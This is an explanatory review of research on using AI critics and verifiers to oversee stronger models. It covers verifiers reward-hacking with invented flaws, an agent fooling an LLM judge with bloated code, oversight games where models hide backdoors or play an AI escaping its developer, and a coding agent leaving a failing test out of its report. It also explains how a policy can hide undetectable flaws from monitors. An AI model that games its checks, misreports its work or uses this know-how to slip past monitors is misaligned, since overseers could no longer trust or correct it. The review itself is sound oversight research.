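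Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). The verifier could earn full reward by giving a flawed proof the right score while citing problems that did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported problems were real. After they added its feedback to the reward, the average quality of the verifier's critiques, as scored by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the verifier's proof scores stayed the same.

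The proof generator, which is the policy here, then trained with the verifier's score as its main reward and an additional reward for assessing its own proofs accurately. Without this training, it tended to label its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find flaws.

As the generator improved, it produced proofs whose flaws the verifier might miss on a single attempt. Shao and colleagues used these proofs to retrain the verifier, which required correct labels. They eventually automated the labeling:

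1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. When an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier checks it several times, and the analysis counts as valid if most of the checks confirm it.
3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof receives that score.
4. If no attempt finds a genuine problem, the proof receives a 1.
5. The remaining proofs go to human experts or are left out.

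This procedure replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in quality checks.

The procedure works for flaws that the verifier finds only occasionally. If one attempt finds a flaw 5 per cent of the time, 64 independent attempts have a 96 per cent chance of finding it at least once. The retrained verifier can then learn to find such flaws on the first attempt. But if the verifier never finds a certain kind of flaw, step 4 labels the proof as correct because every attempt found nothing. Retraining then rewards the verifier for approving proofs with that flaw, and the generator for producing them.

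Some of the reported progress was measured with the same verifier. Its verdicts determined the scores on 91 in-house problems, where the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also determined the scores that showed proofs improving over repeated revisions. A flaw that the verifier never detects would not have lowered any of these scores.

Mathematicians did grade the final competition results. They judged that the model had completely solved 5 of the 6 problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and 11 of the 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition, where its total of 118 out of 120 beat the highest human score of 90. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 of the model's own checks, and for the others, the model usually identified the real flaws in its proofs. This is good evidence that finding no errors was informative on these problems. But the model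 could solve most of them, so few of its best proofs were flawed. Passing the same 64 checks would mean less on open problems, where most attempts fail.

### Who discovers the misses?

Retraining can correct an error the critic missed only if other evidence reveals it. Moya and colleagues prove this for when developers have only the training record. Suppose two worlds have the same policy and verifier, but every accepted answer is correct in one world and some are wrong in the other. The verifier gives the same verdicts in both, so the policy receives the same rewards and changes in the same way. The training records therefore have the same distribution, and no analysis of them can distinguish the two worlds. For the same reason, no method that uses only these records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct answers.

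People can do better because they know things about the task that the verdicts don't contain. *Gaia2* (2026), a paper on a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned during training to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged the outputs, so the judge accepted wrong results. The developers noticed that the outputs looked strange and added a check on style, which stopped the exploit. However, a proof with a subtle gap may not look strange to a reader.

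Mahmoud and colleagues propose a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the list of criteria in its instructions, then compare how likely it is to produce those answers with and without the list. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's scores, and with the weak verifier it stopped improving in the middle of training, while the reward was still rising. This is consistent with the proof by Moya and colleagues, which rules out a guarantee for every possible pattern of errors but leaves room for a useful correlation in particular cases. However, the measure depends on what the policy has learned about the criteria, so it may miss flaws that the policy can't detect. It also indicates only when to stop training, not which answers are flawed.

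Audits provide more direct information. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues checked whether some of the accepted answers were actually correct, then adjusted the training to make the errors they found less likely, while trying not to slow the rise in acceptance. When they audited every accepted answer, 97.2 per cent of the test answers were correct. When they audited a random quarter, 95.2 per cent were correct, compared with 2.2 per cent without audits.

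Partial auditing probably worked so well because the hint offered the same shortcut in every prompt, so correcting some cases also discouraged the rest. The formal guarantee assumes the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces. If a policy has many unrelated kinds of hidden flaws, an audit that finds one kind may do nothing about the others.

The number of audits needed depends on how rare the hidden flaws are. If 8 per cent of accepted answers are flawed, a random sample of 50 has a 98 per cent chance of including at least one. If one in a thousand is flawed, the sample needs about 3,000 answers for a 95 per cent chance. The first grading of the Hard2Verify proofs took an average of 90 minutes per proof. At that rate, 3,000 audits would take 4,500 hours.

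An auditor also has to recognise the flaw without anyone pointing it out, which is the task the judge needed a critic for. Auditors can spend far more time on each answer than a critic does, use different tools or run experiments, so they may find flaws the critic misses. But they can miss flaws too, so an audit that finds nothing is the same kind of evidence as a critic finding nothing.

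## What can a critic weaker than the policy still catch?

A weak critic can catch many of a stronger policy's flaws because it has to show only one flaw in an answer, while the policy has to get the whole answer right. Developers may have to use a weak critic when the policy is their most capable model, or they may prefer an older, smaller model that they trust more. However, a weak critic tends to miss more flaws as the policy improves, and extra attempts make up for this only if each has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw.

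### One flaw is enough

Suppose a proof has 50 steps and the policy gets each one right with probability 0.98, independently of the others. The chance that the whole proof is right is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36 per cent. A critic can catch a flawed proof by recognising just one of the wrong steps, even if it couldn't write such a proof itself.

If a critic has a 0.3 probability of finding each flaw in an answer, independently of the others, the critic finds at least one of $m$ flaws with probability $1 - 0.7^m$. This is 83 per cent for five flaws but only 30 per cent for one. A stronger policy's answers can therefore be harder to refute even if its flaws are no subtler, because each answer contains fewer.

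Saunders and colleagues argue that recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, just as verifying a solution is easier than finding one. This advantage shrinks when the critic has to search for evidence, because a weaker critic can search less. For example, to refute a false claim that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the critic may have to search for one. A weak critic can also miss errors because it lacks the knowledge to see that a step is wrong, or because the policy has learned where the critic doesn't check.

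Pandit and colleagues had three models check the steps of their own competition proofs. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. The paper suggests that verifiers may therefore not need to be as powerful as the models they check. But a checker that approved every step would be right about exactly the share written correctly, so the result means only that each model rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

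*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 as a stand-in for the truth. By that standard, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 15.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but GPT-5.4 agreed with its verdicts on 95.3 per cent of critiques. Across eight models, agreement ranged only from 88 to 96 per cent, while the share of correct answers ranged from 16 to 99 per cent. High agreement is easy to achieve if most of the answers are flawed, or if most are correct, because a model that always gives the same verdict will usually be right. The 95.3 per cent agreement therefore doesn't establish that GPT-3.5 Turbo would catch the rare flaws of a much stronger policy.

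### Stronger policies make flaws that are harder to find

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues compared critics and policies of different sizes on a summarisation task. People found something to criticise roughly 20 per cent less often in summaries by the most capable models than in those by the smallest. Even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, a given critic was less likely to write a helpful critique if a larger model had written the summary.

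Larger models were also better critics, by enough that self-critique still improved with scale. But that result applies to a critic that grows with the policy. If the critic stays small while the policy grows, the flaws in the policy's answers become harder to find and the critic gets no better at finding them.

Saunders and colleagues saw similar but less consistent trends on their artificial tasks, and they had no strong reason to think the improvement in self-critique was a fundamental trend. Their training data also contained more critiques of larger models' answers, which may have helped the critics with those answers, though the researchers thought this effect was minor.

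More recent experiments also find that a fixed critic does worse against stronger policies. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), every verifier judged answers from every generator, and the verifiers rejected a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers when the generator was stronger. Weak generators often contradicted themselves, which made their errors easy to notice. Strong ones might miss a case early and then reason consistently from that mistake, so the rest of the solution looked sound.

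*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) describes a fifteen-model grid of this kind, covering mathematical, knowledge and reasoning problems. A verifier's accuracy rose with its own ability to solve the problem. If a critic has to solve a problem to see what is wrong with an answer, it loses the advantage of needing to find only one flaw. *Anchor and Check* (2026) used models from other families to check decisions. Weaker checkers averaged 0.799 on the performance measure and stronger ones 0.843, and a checker much weaker than its target added little.

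When small models make mistakes as proof checkers, they mostly accept flawed proofs. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared four smaller open models with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on human-graded proofs. On average, the smaller models accepted flawed proofs 13.3 percentage points more often, while the two groups' average rates of rejecting correct proofs differed by only 1.1 points. Sometimes a checker repeated the proof's faulty reasoning and approved it. In other cases, it supplied a missing argument itself and then treated the proof as complete, so a critic that can repair a flaw may still fail to report it.

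Some developers have the policy respond to the weak critic. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticises answers by Phi-4 (14 billion), which then revises them. This can be useful even if many critiques are wrong, since the stronger model can ignore those. But a better revision doesn't prove that the critic found the flaw, because the stronger model may have found it by rereading its answer.

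### Measuring the effect of a capability gap

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how often a weaker overseer succeeds against a stronger model. They had language models play four games between a Guard, which oversees, and a Houdini, which tries to evade oversight. Each model received a separate rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. If the Houdini's rating is $E_H$ and the Guard's is $E_G$, the Guard wins with probability

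$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}.$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model understood the task, then rise roughly in a straight line, then level off once the model played optimally. They used the fitted lines to predict the Guard's success against a Houdini whose general rating was 400 points higher.

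| Game | The Houdini's task | The Guard's task | Who gains more from general ability | Predicted Guard success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Eliminate villagers without being identified | Identify the Houdini through discussion and vote it out | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Argue for an assigned side | Judge which side is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a malfunction in a program | Inspect the code for hidden behaviour | Houdini | 10.0% |
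| Wargames | Play an AI trying to escape from its developer | Play the monitor trying to stop it | Guard | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Also, the Guard in that game is a judge, not a critic, so a higher score would not mean that a weak critic finds more flaws.

Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to critique. The backdoor had to pass the program's ordinary tests and produce a wrong output on an input the Houdini chose. More capable Houdinis won more often, mainly because they were better at writing working backdoors. Once a model had produced one, greater general ability did not make it more likely to deceive the Guard, so the game provides little evidence that stronger models hide flaws better. Engels and colleagues also note that the backdoors were simpler than real attacks and often obvious to people.

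The predictions in the table allow for several stages of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed. In a game that favours neither side, a Guard 400 points weaker than the Houdini has a 9 per cent chance of succeeding. With a model halfway between them, each stage has a 24 per cent chance, but both succeed only 6 per cent of the time.

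Extra stages help if the task itself favours the Guard. Suppose a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability, and so an even chance against one that is 400 points more capable. Splitting that gap into two equal stages gives a 76 per cent chance of success at each stage and a 58 per cent chance of success at both. Engels and colleagues found the same pattern in their calculations, and found that a single stage was best when the game favoured the Houdini.

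These percentages are extrapolated from games played by older models such as GPT-4o, which tried to evade oversight only because their prompts told them to. The calculation for several stages also assumes failures are independent, although one overlooked flaw could affect every later stage. The more useful result is that the effect of a capability gap depends on the task, so developers would need to measure it for the kind of answers they want to check.

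### Making the policy easier to check

Developers can train the policy to write answers that a weak model can check, instead of strengthening the critic. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school maths problems. The policy, called the prover, was rewarded in its "helpful" role for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier provers, including the sneaky ones.

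This worked similarly with verifiers that used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When the verifier used only a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions were hard to read. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

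Within the range of sizes that worked, larger verifiers were harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained separate sneaky provers to attack each verifier. After the initial round, none found a way within 8,000 training steps to exploit a verifier a hundredth of the prover's size. Verifiers a thousandth of the prover's size remained vulnerable to some attacks until the fourth round.

The sneaky prover's early solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones had one subtle error in an otherwise sound argument. People judging these solutions under a time limit also became less accurate, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. People became faster and more accurate over the rounds when judging the helpful prover's solutions.

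The helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The other model's solutions, however, eventually became almost unintelligible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) therefore uses one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to rewrite the solution so that a weaker verifier can check it. The paper reports stable training without the loss of accuracy. The translator has to be faithful, because the verifier can't catch the solver's errors if the translator silently corrects or conceals them. In theory, the translator is faithful at any equilibrium of the game, but training is not guaranteed to reach one.

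Kirchner and colleagues also relied on problems with known answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the provers. Developers don't have such answers for the tasks that most need oversight. And the small verifier produces only a score, which doesn't show a human judge where a flaw is.

### How far more attempts can go

A small model costs less to run, so a developer can have it criticise the same answer many times. If each attempt independently finds a particular flaw with probability $p$, all $k$ attempts miss it with probability $(1-p)^k$. But $p$ varies from flaw to flaw, and its average is not enough to predict what fraction of flaws all $k$ attempts will miss.

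The table shows the share of flaws missed by three imaginary critics, each of which finds 15.5 per cent of flaws in a single attempt.

| Attempts | Every flaw has $p = 0.155$ | Half have $p = 0.3$, half $p = 0.01$ | Half have $p = 0.31$, half $p = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| 10 | 19% | 47% | 51% |
| 100 | less than 0.001% | 18% | 50% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.001% | 0.002% | 50% |

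After ten attempts, the critic in the middle column has found nearly all the easy flaws, and 97 per cent of those it still misses are hard ones. Further progress is therefore much slower than you would expect from the first few attempts. Its results so far also look almost the same as those of the critic in the last column, which will never find the remaining flaws. A developer might need dozens more attempts to tell the two critics apart.

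Researchers have studied this effect mainly in problem-solving, where "coverage" means the share of problems that at least one attempt solves. The same mathematics applies to critics if a correct judge checks every critique, because a flaw then counts as found once any attempt finds it.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) let models try each problem up to 10,000 times. On a set of competitive programming problems, Gemma-2B solved 0.02 per cent with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. On a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9 per cent with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, 13 percentage points more than the best single-attempt system at the time. With five attempts, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 also solved more issues than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with one, at less than a third of the price. Weaker models can therefore sometimes outperform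 stronger ones, at least when the stronger ones get only one attempt.

But the eight Pythia models solved none of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts each. Brown and colleagues suggest that these models had seen too little code in training. A critic that lacks the relevant knowledge may likewise fail to find certain flaws, however many times it tries.

Averages can be badly misleading even for a more capable model. Iyengar (2026) calculates in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27 per cent on each attempt at 128 maths problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96 per cent of them. The actual figure is 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

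Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how such a mixture of easy and hard problems affects progress. If $g(p)$ describes how the single-attempt probabilities are distributed over flaws, the average miss rate after $k$ attempts is

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^k\, g(p)\, dp.$$

For any one flaw with $p$ above zero, the chance of a miss falls exponentially with $k$. For large $k$, however, the integral depends almost entirely on the flaws with very small $p$. If $g(p)$ is roughly proportional to $p^{b-1}$ near zero, the average miss rate falls only in proportion to $k^{-b}$. With $b = 0.3$, ten times as many attempts would only halve the average miss rate.

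Schaeffer and colleagues found distributions of this kind for maths problems and for attempts to make AI models comply with harmful requests. The second case resembles critique, because the attacker searches for an input that exposes a failure. For Llama 3 8B, repeated attacks eventually succeeded on every request, and the attacks' average failure rate fell faster than any power law. More attempts are therefore very effective when no case is extremely difficult, but a developer can't assume that none of a stronger policy's flaws are extremely difficult to find.

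### Why repetition works in proof systems

Complexity theorists routinely repeat checks to make the chance of error negligible. For example, any problem in NP has certificates in a special format that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen bits. As *State of the Art Report* (2023) explains, one such check may accept a false claim with probability one half, but the probability that $\sigma$ independent checks all accept it is at most $2^{-\sigma}$, which is less than one in a million for twenty checks.

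Repetition also works if the verifier sometimes rejects true claims. Suppose it accepts every true claim with probability at least $a$ and every false claim with probability at most $b$, where $a > b$. The verifier can run the check $T$ times and accept the claim if the share of successful checks is above the midpoint between $a$ and $b$. For independent checks, a standard bound limits the probability of either kind of error to

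$$e^{-T(a-b)^2/2}.$$

With $a = 2/3$ and $b = 1/3$, 200 checks reduce the probability of error to less than 1 in 60,000. *Quantum Proofs* (2016) describes a similar procedure for proofs made of quantum states, where the error also falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

These results depend on the prover supplying good evidence for "every true claim". Any failure therefore comes from the verifier's random choices, which change on each run. A trained critic fails when its search doesn't find the evidence. Its random choices also change on each run, but its knowledge and abilities don't, so its chance of finding a particular flaw may be close to zero every time.

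Repetition would be just as reliable for a critic with some minimum chance of finding any given checkable flaw. If that minimum were 1 per cent, about 690 attempts would reduce the chance of missing the flaw to one in a thousand. But no polynomial-time critic has such a minimum unless NP = RP.

### Different attempts instead of repeated ones

A critic that has almost no chance of finding a flaw with one prompt may do better with another. Naik and colleagues had an AI coding agent search for prompts that would help GPT-OSS-120B, one of their smaller models, find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. The agent produced 12 prompts with different strategies. One instructed the model to look for counterexamples to each lemma. Another instructed it to try to repair the proof and to reject any proof that needed repairs. The model tends to fill gaps silently, and this prompt used that tendency to detect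 them.

The model found the correct error in 137 of the 140 proofs with at least one of the 12 prompts, but in only 108 with the strictest single prompt. With the same prompts, the even smaller GPT-OSS-20B also flagged 137 errors, but Qwen3.5-35B flagged only 90. The search refined the prompts on these same 140 proofs, so the results probably overstate how well the prompts would work on new proofs. Another model wrote the reference descriptions of the errors, and the researchers inspected only 15 of them.

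In a separate comparison, Naik and colleagues judged each proof by combining 12 checks that used varied prompts. This was more accurate than running the best single prompt 12 times. Merging all the instructions into one long prompt helped little, so the model apparently needed separate attempts to pursue the different strategies.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had a model check a whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check reported an error. With up to seven checks, GPT-5-mini caught 82 per cent of flawed proofs, compared with about 66 per cent for a single check. But it also rejected 15 per cent of the proofs labeled correct, up from 8 per cent.

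A second model can also vary the attempts, but it may do poorly on the same problems as the first. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved the same maths problems.

### False alarms

Every additional attempt can also produce a false alarm for the judge to check. The judge can stop at the first valid critique, but a sound answer has none, so the judge has to check every objection to it.

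Suppose a policy writes 100 answers, 20 of which have one flaw each. Half of these flaws have $p = 0.3$ and half have $p = 0.01$, as in the middle column of the table. On a sound answer, each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of raising a false alarm. With ten attempts per answer, the critic finds about 11 flaws and raises 80 false alarms on the sound answers. With a hundred, it finds about 16 flaws and raises 800 false alarms. The judge therefore has to check nearly 130 more false alarms for each extra flaw found. At five minutes each, the 720 extra alarms would take 60 hours to check, or less if many repeated the same objection.

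Weak critics may also produce worse false alarms. Huang and colleagues examined cases in which a model had rejected a proof that human graders had labeled correct. Only 2 of 20 objections from GPT-5 were nonsense, and 9 identified critical errors that the graders had missed. Of 20 objections from the small model Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 were nonsense. Extra attempts by the small model would therefore create more work for the judge than the same number of attempts by a stronger one.

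Developers could reduce this work by passing on only the objections that most attempts raise, but they would lose the benefit of repetition. If each of 11 attempts has a 30 per cent chance of finding a flaw, at least one finds it 98 per cent of the time, while a majority finds it only 8 per cent of the time. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, majority voting made almost no difference to performance.

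A rule that needs fewer checks to agree before rejecting a proof misses fewer flaws. Naik and colleagues' final system rejected a proof if at least 5 of the 12 checks rejected it. Individual prompts from their earlier search had rejected up to 37 per cent of correct proofs. With the new prompts and this rule, GPT-OSS-120B rejected 14 per cent of correct proofs and accepted 14 per cent of flawed ones.

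Alternatively, another model could check each objection before the judge sees it. But if that model replaced the judge, its mistakes would limit what further attempts could achieve. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this point about models that keep generating solutions until one passes an imperfect test. More attempts can't reduce the test's error rate, and the best number of attempts is often below ten. In the example with 100 attempts per answer, a checking model that accepted only 2 per cent of false alarms would still reject about 18 per cent of sound answers.

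## Is a critic as capable as the policy enough?

Since a critic that stays the same misses more flaws as the policy improves, one remedy is to keep the critic as capable as the policy. The simplest way is to use the same model in both roles. Saunders and colleagues hoped that an "equally smart" critic would help people notice flaws in answers that only look good. This hope depends on an argument from symmetry:

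1. The critic shares the policy's weights, or at least its training, so it knows whatever the policy knows.
2. A harmful flaw is one that the policy knows about.
3. The critic can state what it knows in a form the judge can check.
4. Training rewards the critic for stating it.

If all four premises hold, the critic reports every harmful flaw. It may still miss some flaws, as every bounded critic does, but the policy wouldn't detect those either, and they count as harmless in this argument.

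Saunders and colleagues state the first premise themselves. They expected the critic to "know" about any mistake that the answering model knew about, because the two were trained jointly. The third premise is doubtful because models sometimes detect flaws that they can't point out. Developers have some control over the fourth, since they choose the reward. But even with two identical models and a good reward, the policy can have information that the critic lacks, and both can miss the same mistake.

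Chen and colleagues raise a similar doubt about debate. Debate needs models of equal ability, and it also needs one of them to be truthful. This second requirement depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, and arithmetic is a counterexample to that assumption.

### What the policy learns while it works

A fresh copy of the policy has the same weights, but these contain only what the model learned in training. While working on an answer, the policy also makes random choices, reads files and runs programs. A critic that receives only the question and the answer doesn't see those choices, the contents of the files or the output of the programs.

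Suppose the policy picks two random 300-digit primes, one ending in 3 and the other in 7, and multiplies them to get $N$, which ends in 1. The policy then claims that no prime factor of $N$ ends in 7. The last digit of $N$ doesn't settle the matter, since two primes whose product ends in 1 can end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, or 9 and 9. The claim has a checkable flaw, because the judge could divide $N$ by the factor that ends in 7 and find no remainder. But to produce that factor, the critic would have to factor a 600-digit number, which is infeasible with known methods. The policy didn't have to factor $N$ to make the false claim, because it chose the primes itself.

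Multiplying primes is thought to be an example of a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Formally, a function $f$ is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it, but for every randomised polynomial-time algorithm $A$, the probability over random $n$-bit inputs $x$ that

$$f(A(f(x))) = f(x)$$

eventually falls below $1/n^k$ for every $k$ as $n$ grows. In other words, $A$ almost never finds $x$ or any other input with the same output.

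Problems that are hard to solve, but that somebody can generate together with their solutions, exist if and only if one-way functions do. If $f$ is one-way, anyone can pick a random $x$, publish $f(x)$ and ask for an input that gives this output, already knowing that $x$ is a solution. Conversely, suppose a fast generator turns random bits $\rho$ into a problem $y$ and a solution $w$, and no fast algorithm can solve more than a negligible share of these problems. Let $f(\rho) = y$. Anyone who could invert $f$ could find random bits that produce $y$ and run the generator on them to get a solution. So $f$ must be one-way.

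Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and P ≠ NP is not known to imply that they do. If they didn't exist, a critic could usually recover secrets of this kind from the policy's answer, but most of modern cryptography would also be insecure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can also plant flaws in it that no efficient inspection would detect, as Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022.

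These results show that equal ability is not enough in principle. An honest policy has no reason to hide factors, but private information also arises in ordinary work. A coding agent may read forty files, see a test fail and leave the failure out of its report. To find the failure, a critic that sees only the new code would have to think of running the same test. This is much easier than factoring $N$, but the critic may still not do it.

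### Informed oversight

In 2016 Paul Christiano described the general difficulty as the "informed oversight problem": how can an overseer learn what the agent knows about the quality of its own action? Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work, gives a formal version. An overseer rewards an agent with $B(y)$ for an action $y$ whose true value is $U(y)$. The agent has the right incentive if $B(y)$ is an "efficient estimate" of $U(y)$ relative to the agent. In effect, for every action $y$ the agent could choose,

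$$E[B(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}] = E[U(y) \mid \text{what the agent knows}].$$

The agent must not be able to pick an action that it expects the overseer to overrate.

The false claim about $N$ violates this condition even if the overseer reasons perfectly. Among random pairs of large primes whose product ends in 1, about half include a prime that ends in 7. The overseer therefore can't do better than give the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, which would be well calibrated over many such numbers. But the policy knows that this claim is false, so it expects the overseer to overrate it. The problem can arise even if the overseer is more capable than the policy, so matching their abilities doesn't solve it.

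Arbital discusses showing the overseer the agent's thoughts as a partial remedy. Another idea is to have the agent explain its action, and to reward it for both the overseer's rating and how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation may lower the rating, in which case the agent may do better by not giving that explanation. A separate critic doesn't have this conflict if its reward depends only on finding valid critiques.

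Developers can also give the critic the policy's full working record instead of relying on an explanation. A language model computes the probabilities for each word from its weights and the text so far, then draws a word at random, so its private information comes from these draws and from inputs such as files and test results. A critic with the same weights and the full record has all of this information. If the record contains the two primes, the critic can easily refute the false claim about $N$. This makes the first premise hold, as long as the record is complete and the critic notices what matters in it.

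There is little direct evidence of how much this helps. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) had a model look for 150 planted errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts that it had written. It reviewed them either in the session that had produced them or in a fresh one. Its F1 score, which falls with both missed errors and unmatched reports, was 27.1 per cent in the original session and 28.6 per cent in a fresh one, not a significant difference. However, Song (2026) explains in *When Does a Second Model Help?* that the model had inserted the errors in separate sessions. The original sessions therefore contained no private information about the errors, so the comparison can't show whether such information would help a critic.

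Continuing the policy's own session may even make errors harder to catch. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) describes a "blind spot" in which models correct an error when it comes from somebody else but not when the same error appears in their own output. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports an average blind-spot rate of 64.5 per cent for fourteen open models. Appending "Wait" to the model's output reduced this rate by 89.3 per cent, so the models apparently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors but didn't use it. This suggests that a developer should give the policy's reasoning to a fresh critic as a document, rather than ask the policy to continue.

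### Mistakes the policy doesn't know about

The second premise, that a harmful flaw is one the policy knows about, is plausible if the main worry is a policy that deceives people on purpose. But an incorrect drug dose can harm a patient whether or not the policy knows about the error. A copy of the policy will probably notice the error if it came from an unlucky random choice, but will probably approve the dose if the policy learned it in training.

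The same problem can affect different models if they learned similar things. To measure how similar two models are, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, compare how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose two models each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. If they erred independently and chose among the three wrong options at random, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2/3$, or about 65 per cent, of the questions. If they actually agree on 75 per cent, $\kappa$ is about 0.28. Goel and colleagues' version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so it doesn't treat two models as opposites when one splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and the other splits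 it 49 to 51.

Goel and colleagues then had nine language models, without access to the correct answers, grade 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions. All nine gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between grade and similarity. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because the more similar models also tended to be more accurate. Controlling for accuracy reduced the correlations to between 0.35 and 0.65, but they remained significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, however, the Llama model was right 51 per cent of the time and the small Qwen model only 41 per cent.

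Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend continues, a critic that matches the policy in ability may become less useful as both improve. They caution that they measured similarity on multiple-choice questions and established only a correlation between similarity and the graders' leniency.

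*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both get a question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Agreement was higher for models from the same company or with the same architecture, and more accurate models agreed more even when company and architecture differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

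These figures matter most for a critic that checks an answer by working out its own and comparing the two. Suppose the critic correctly answers half of the questions that the policy gets wrong. If the two give the same answer to 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong, the critic approves 30 per cent of the policy's wrong answers. It rejects another 20 per cent but proposes a different wrong answer, which at least alerts the judge to a problem.

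Adding more critics helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. But critics don't need a majority if a judge can check their objections correctly. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, though this figure may overstate the benefit of pooling critics. Fifteen models guessing at random on four-option questions would include a correct answer nearly 99 per cent of the time, without giving the judge any reason to believe it.

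### Reviewing one's own answers

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models are especially lenient towards their own errors. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as whether a scan shows a certain abnormality. The models then judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. Each judgment took place in a fresh session, so a model judging its own answer had no record of having written it.

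All six models accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models. After Jin and colleagues adjusted for each model's general leniency and how convincing its errors were, the odds of accepting an error were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high when it was the model's own. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept between 70 and 90 per cent of its own.

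When Jin and colleagues hid the models' wrong answers and asked the same questions again, the new answers matched or were compatible with the original errors in 79 per cent of cases. A copy of the policy therefore often approves an error because it would make the same one itself, and hiding the policy's answer doesn't solve this.

Jin and colleagues let the models revise their answers over five rounds, with the models' own verdicts as feedback. Depending on the dataset, the models corrected only 1.5 to 5.9 per cent of the initially wrong answers, while 67 to 96 per cent were still wrong and accepted at the end. These models were much smaller than the leading ones, and they accepted fewer wrong answers on general questions than on medical ones, so the exact rates may differ for larger models and other subjects.

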